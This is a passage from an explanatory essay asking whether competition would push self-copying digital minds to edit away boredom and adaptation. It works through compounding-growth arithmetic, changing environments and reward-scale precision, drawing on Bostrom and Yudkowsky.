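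Bostrom thinks people have escaped this pressure so far partly because they reproduce slowly and don't try to have as many descendants as they can. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and a population of them might double within days. Some play might survive as a display of fitness that uses up resources, like a peacock's tail. But minds that reproduce by copying don't have to attract mates, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would need fewer resources to verify its abilities.

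If the argument holds, agents that never get bored with drudgery would replace those that do, provided that drudgery is the most productive work. If the most productive work were research, an agent that repeated one task forever would lose to one that looked for better methods, whether or not the second agent felt anything. Bostrom presents the scenario as a possibility and doesn't claim it is the likely outcome.

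### What a 1% advantage can do

Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and one grows 1% more per generation because it has deleted its boredom. After 1,000 generations, the faster-growing lineage is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, times as large as the other. Even if it started a million times smaller, it would catch up after about 1,390 generations. Software that copied itself once a day would go through 1,000 generations in less than three years, compared with 25,000 years for humans at 25 years per generation.

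The arithmetic is certain, but the 1% is an assumption. The result also requires the advantage to be real, inherited and unchecked.

**The advantage may not be real.** Deleting boredom might help while the world is stable but be disastrous when it changes. Suppose the edited lineage gains 1% on its rival in each of 99 generations, then loses two-thirds of its relative size in the next because it fails to notice a change. The 99 generations of gains multiply its relative size by 2.68, so each full cycle leaves it with 89% of what it started with. If the two lineages began at equal size, the edited one would be about a third as large as its rival after ten cycles. Without those changes, it would be about 21,000 times as large. The best outlook for Gao and Edelman's simulated foragers also depended on their environment, in their case on how much of what they found was poisonous.

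A changing world can also favour a lineage that contains both types. Suppose good and bad years alternate, with these effects on the number of descendants:

| Lineage | Stable year | Year of change | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All content | × 2 | × 0.4 | × 0.8 |
| All restless | × 0.8 | × 1.2 | × 0.96 |
| Every parent makes half of each | × 1.4 | × 0.8 | × 1.12 |

The lineage that mixes restless and content agents grows, while the two lineages with only one type shrink. Competition between lineages would then preserve some restless agents, even though content ones do much better in stable years.

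**Descendants may not inherit the advantage.** If 1% of the edited lineage's offspring became restless again each generation, the growth factor for content agents would be 1.01 × 0.99, or 0.9999, and their advantage would disappear. Digital copying makes this less likely, because error-correcting codes can prevent nearly all accidental changes. But Bostrom points out that growth, learning and new abilities could still change an agent's motives in unforeseen ways. Rivals could also copy a successful edit, which would stop the two lineages from diverging but remove boredom from both.

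**Weak competition may limit the advantage.** Bostrom distinguishes two ways a lineage can be outcompeted: it can lose its resources and die out, or keep them and become a smaller share of a growing population. With spare resources and secure property, a restless lineage could stay the same size while its rival became 21,000 times larger. Tim Tyler, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about boredom, suggests in a video on mate choice that competition among people may stay weak for a long time because resources are abundant, no predators are in sight, and people are forming huge cooperative networks. But resources that are abundant for people, who reproduce slowly, might not be abundant for agents whose numbers double every few days.

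Coordination could deliberately remove the edited lineage's advantage. A tax of 1% per generation would cancel its gain, just as the 1% loss to restlessness did. Bostrom proposes such taxes and subsidies, but argues that a single country couldn't sustain them because rivals without the tax would outgrow it. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making power, could control the process. That power could be a democratic government or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code, but he acknowledges that it might also be a permanent, worldwide tyranny.

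### Adaptation that makes up for coarse measurement

An agent that adapts because its feelings are imprecise could edit itself either to keep moving its scale or to make the scale finer. The ten-step scale used earlier shows how much each edit helps. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two rewards, each equally likely to be anything from 60 to 70. If it spreads its ten levels over 0 to 100, both rewards fall on the same level and it has to guess, which loses an average of 1.67 points per choice, or 2.5% of what a perfect chooser would get. Re-centring the scale recovers nearly all of this loss.

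If growth is proportional to reward, that gain is larger than the 1% in the compounding example, so competition should strongly favour re-centring. With a thousand levels spread over the same range, the agent loses only about 0.00025%, because it confuses only rewards that are almost identical. A rival that re-centred its scale would outgrow the agent by about a quarter of 1% over 1,000 generations, and even that advantage would disappear if moving the scale slightly slowed the rival's growth.

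Adaptation of this kind should therefore last only as long as precision takes a lot of resources. The figures follow from the model, and the dopamine recordings from monkeys are some evidence that brains measure value coarsely, but the claim that a self-editing agent would choose the finer scale is an inference. An agent could also store each reward's true size separately, so it would know the rich valley was better even after its reference point had moved. It would get the benefit of adaptation without misleading itself.

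### Boredom that saves computation

Boredom may exist to save attention. The person in the earlier example lost a tenth of their working time to deciding whether to continue. An agent with a reliable automatic signal that takes no time would have an advantage of about 11% over that person. Compounded over 50 generations, that advantage would make the agent's lineage nearly 200 times larger than the person's.

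A self-editing agent could reduce this advantage by giving the decision to a separate processor. But the proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis implies that no practical method is likely to solve every problem with changing options, so the agent would probably keep some shortcut. This is the best-supported part of the argument, although everyday problems may be much easier than the worst ones.

The argument does not require the shortcut to hurt or to resemble human boredom. The Atari agents built by Pîslar and colleagues used an automatic trigger, with mixed results. A self-editing agent could keep the interruption but correct mistakes like that of Geana's players, who left the best-paying game because it was dull. For example, it might weaken the signal when it knew it had nothing to learn. Competition would then favour a retuned signal over the inherited one.

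### Signals that guard against change

Adaptation can stop an agent from pursuing a reward that has disappeared, and boredom can send it back to an option that has improved. The evidence for adaptation comes from artificial agents such as those of Dubey and colleagues, which benefited from it mainly when the food moved. An agent in a changing world should therefore keep some way of responding to such changes, though it might use an explicit rule for discarding old data instead of adaptation or boredom.

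Long quiet periods favour removing the safeguard. At a 1% disadvantage per generation, a lineage that kept it and started as half the population would shrink to about 1/146 of the population after 500 quiet generations. If a change then killed every agent without the safeguard, the few that had kept it would make up the whole population. If none had kept it, the population would die out. Selection can't prepare a population for an event that hasn't happened yet, but an agent that edits itself can keep a safeguard because it expects to need it. Whether it would do so depends on how much it doubts its own forecasts. This last step is an argument that the grid experiments didn't test, since they used agents that designers had tuned in advance.

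### Novelty that an agent values for itself

If Yudkowsky is right that people value novelty for its own sake, goal protection applies to that value. A realistic agent that held it would refuse to delete it, even if deleting it would make the agent more productive. The agent might still change which things can bore it. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that found every game different until it learned to watch its own code and saw itself repeatedly running the same few procedures. He suggests that a mind that can edit itself could exempt such basic processes from boredom and keep seeking novelty in the games.

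An agent could further reduce the competitive disadvantage of its taste for novelty by leaving dull work to machines that feel nothing. Bostrom expects many such machines to be useful to eudaemonic agents. The agent could also postpone its enjoyment. After 1,000 generations, an agent that spends 1% of its growth on novelty in each generation has fallen 21,000-fold behind a rival that spends nothing. If it waits until then to start spending, it keeps up with the rival and has 21,000 times as much to spend.

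But an agent that must always keep competing never gets to enjoy what it has saved. Bostrom also warns that its values might drift in the meantime, or that more productive rivals might take its property. This case therefore rests almost entirely on argument. The compounding is simple arithmetic, but whether the agent ever gets its novelty depends on property rights, cooperation and values remaining stable. Unless generations become very short, they would have to remain stable for longer than any known institution has lasted.
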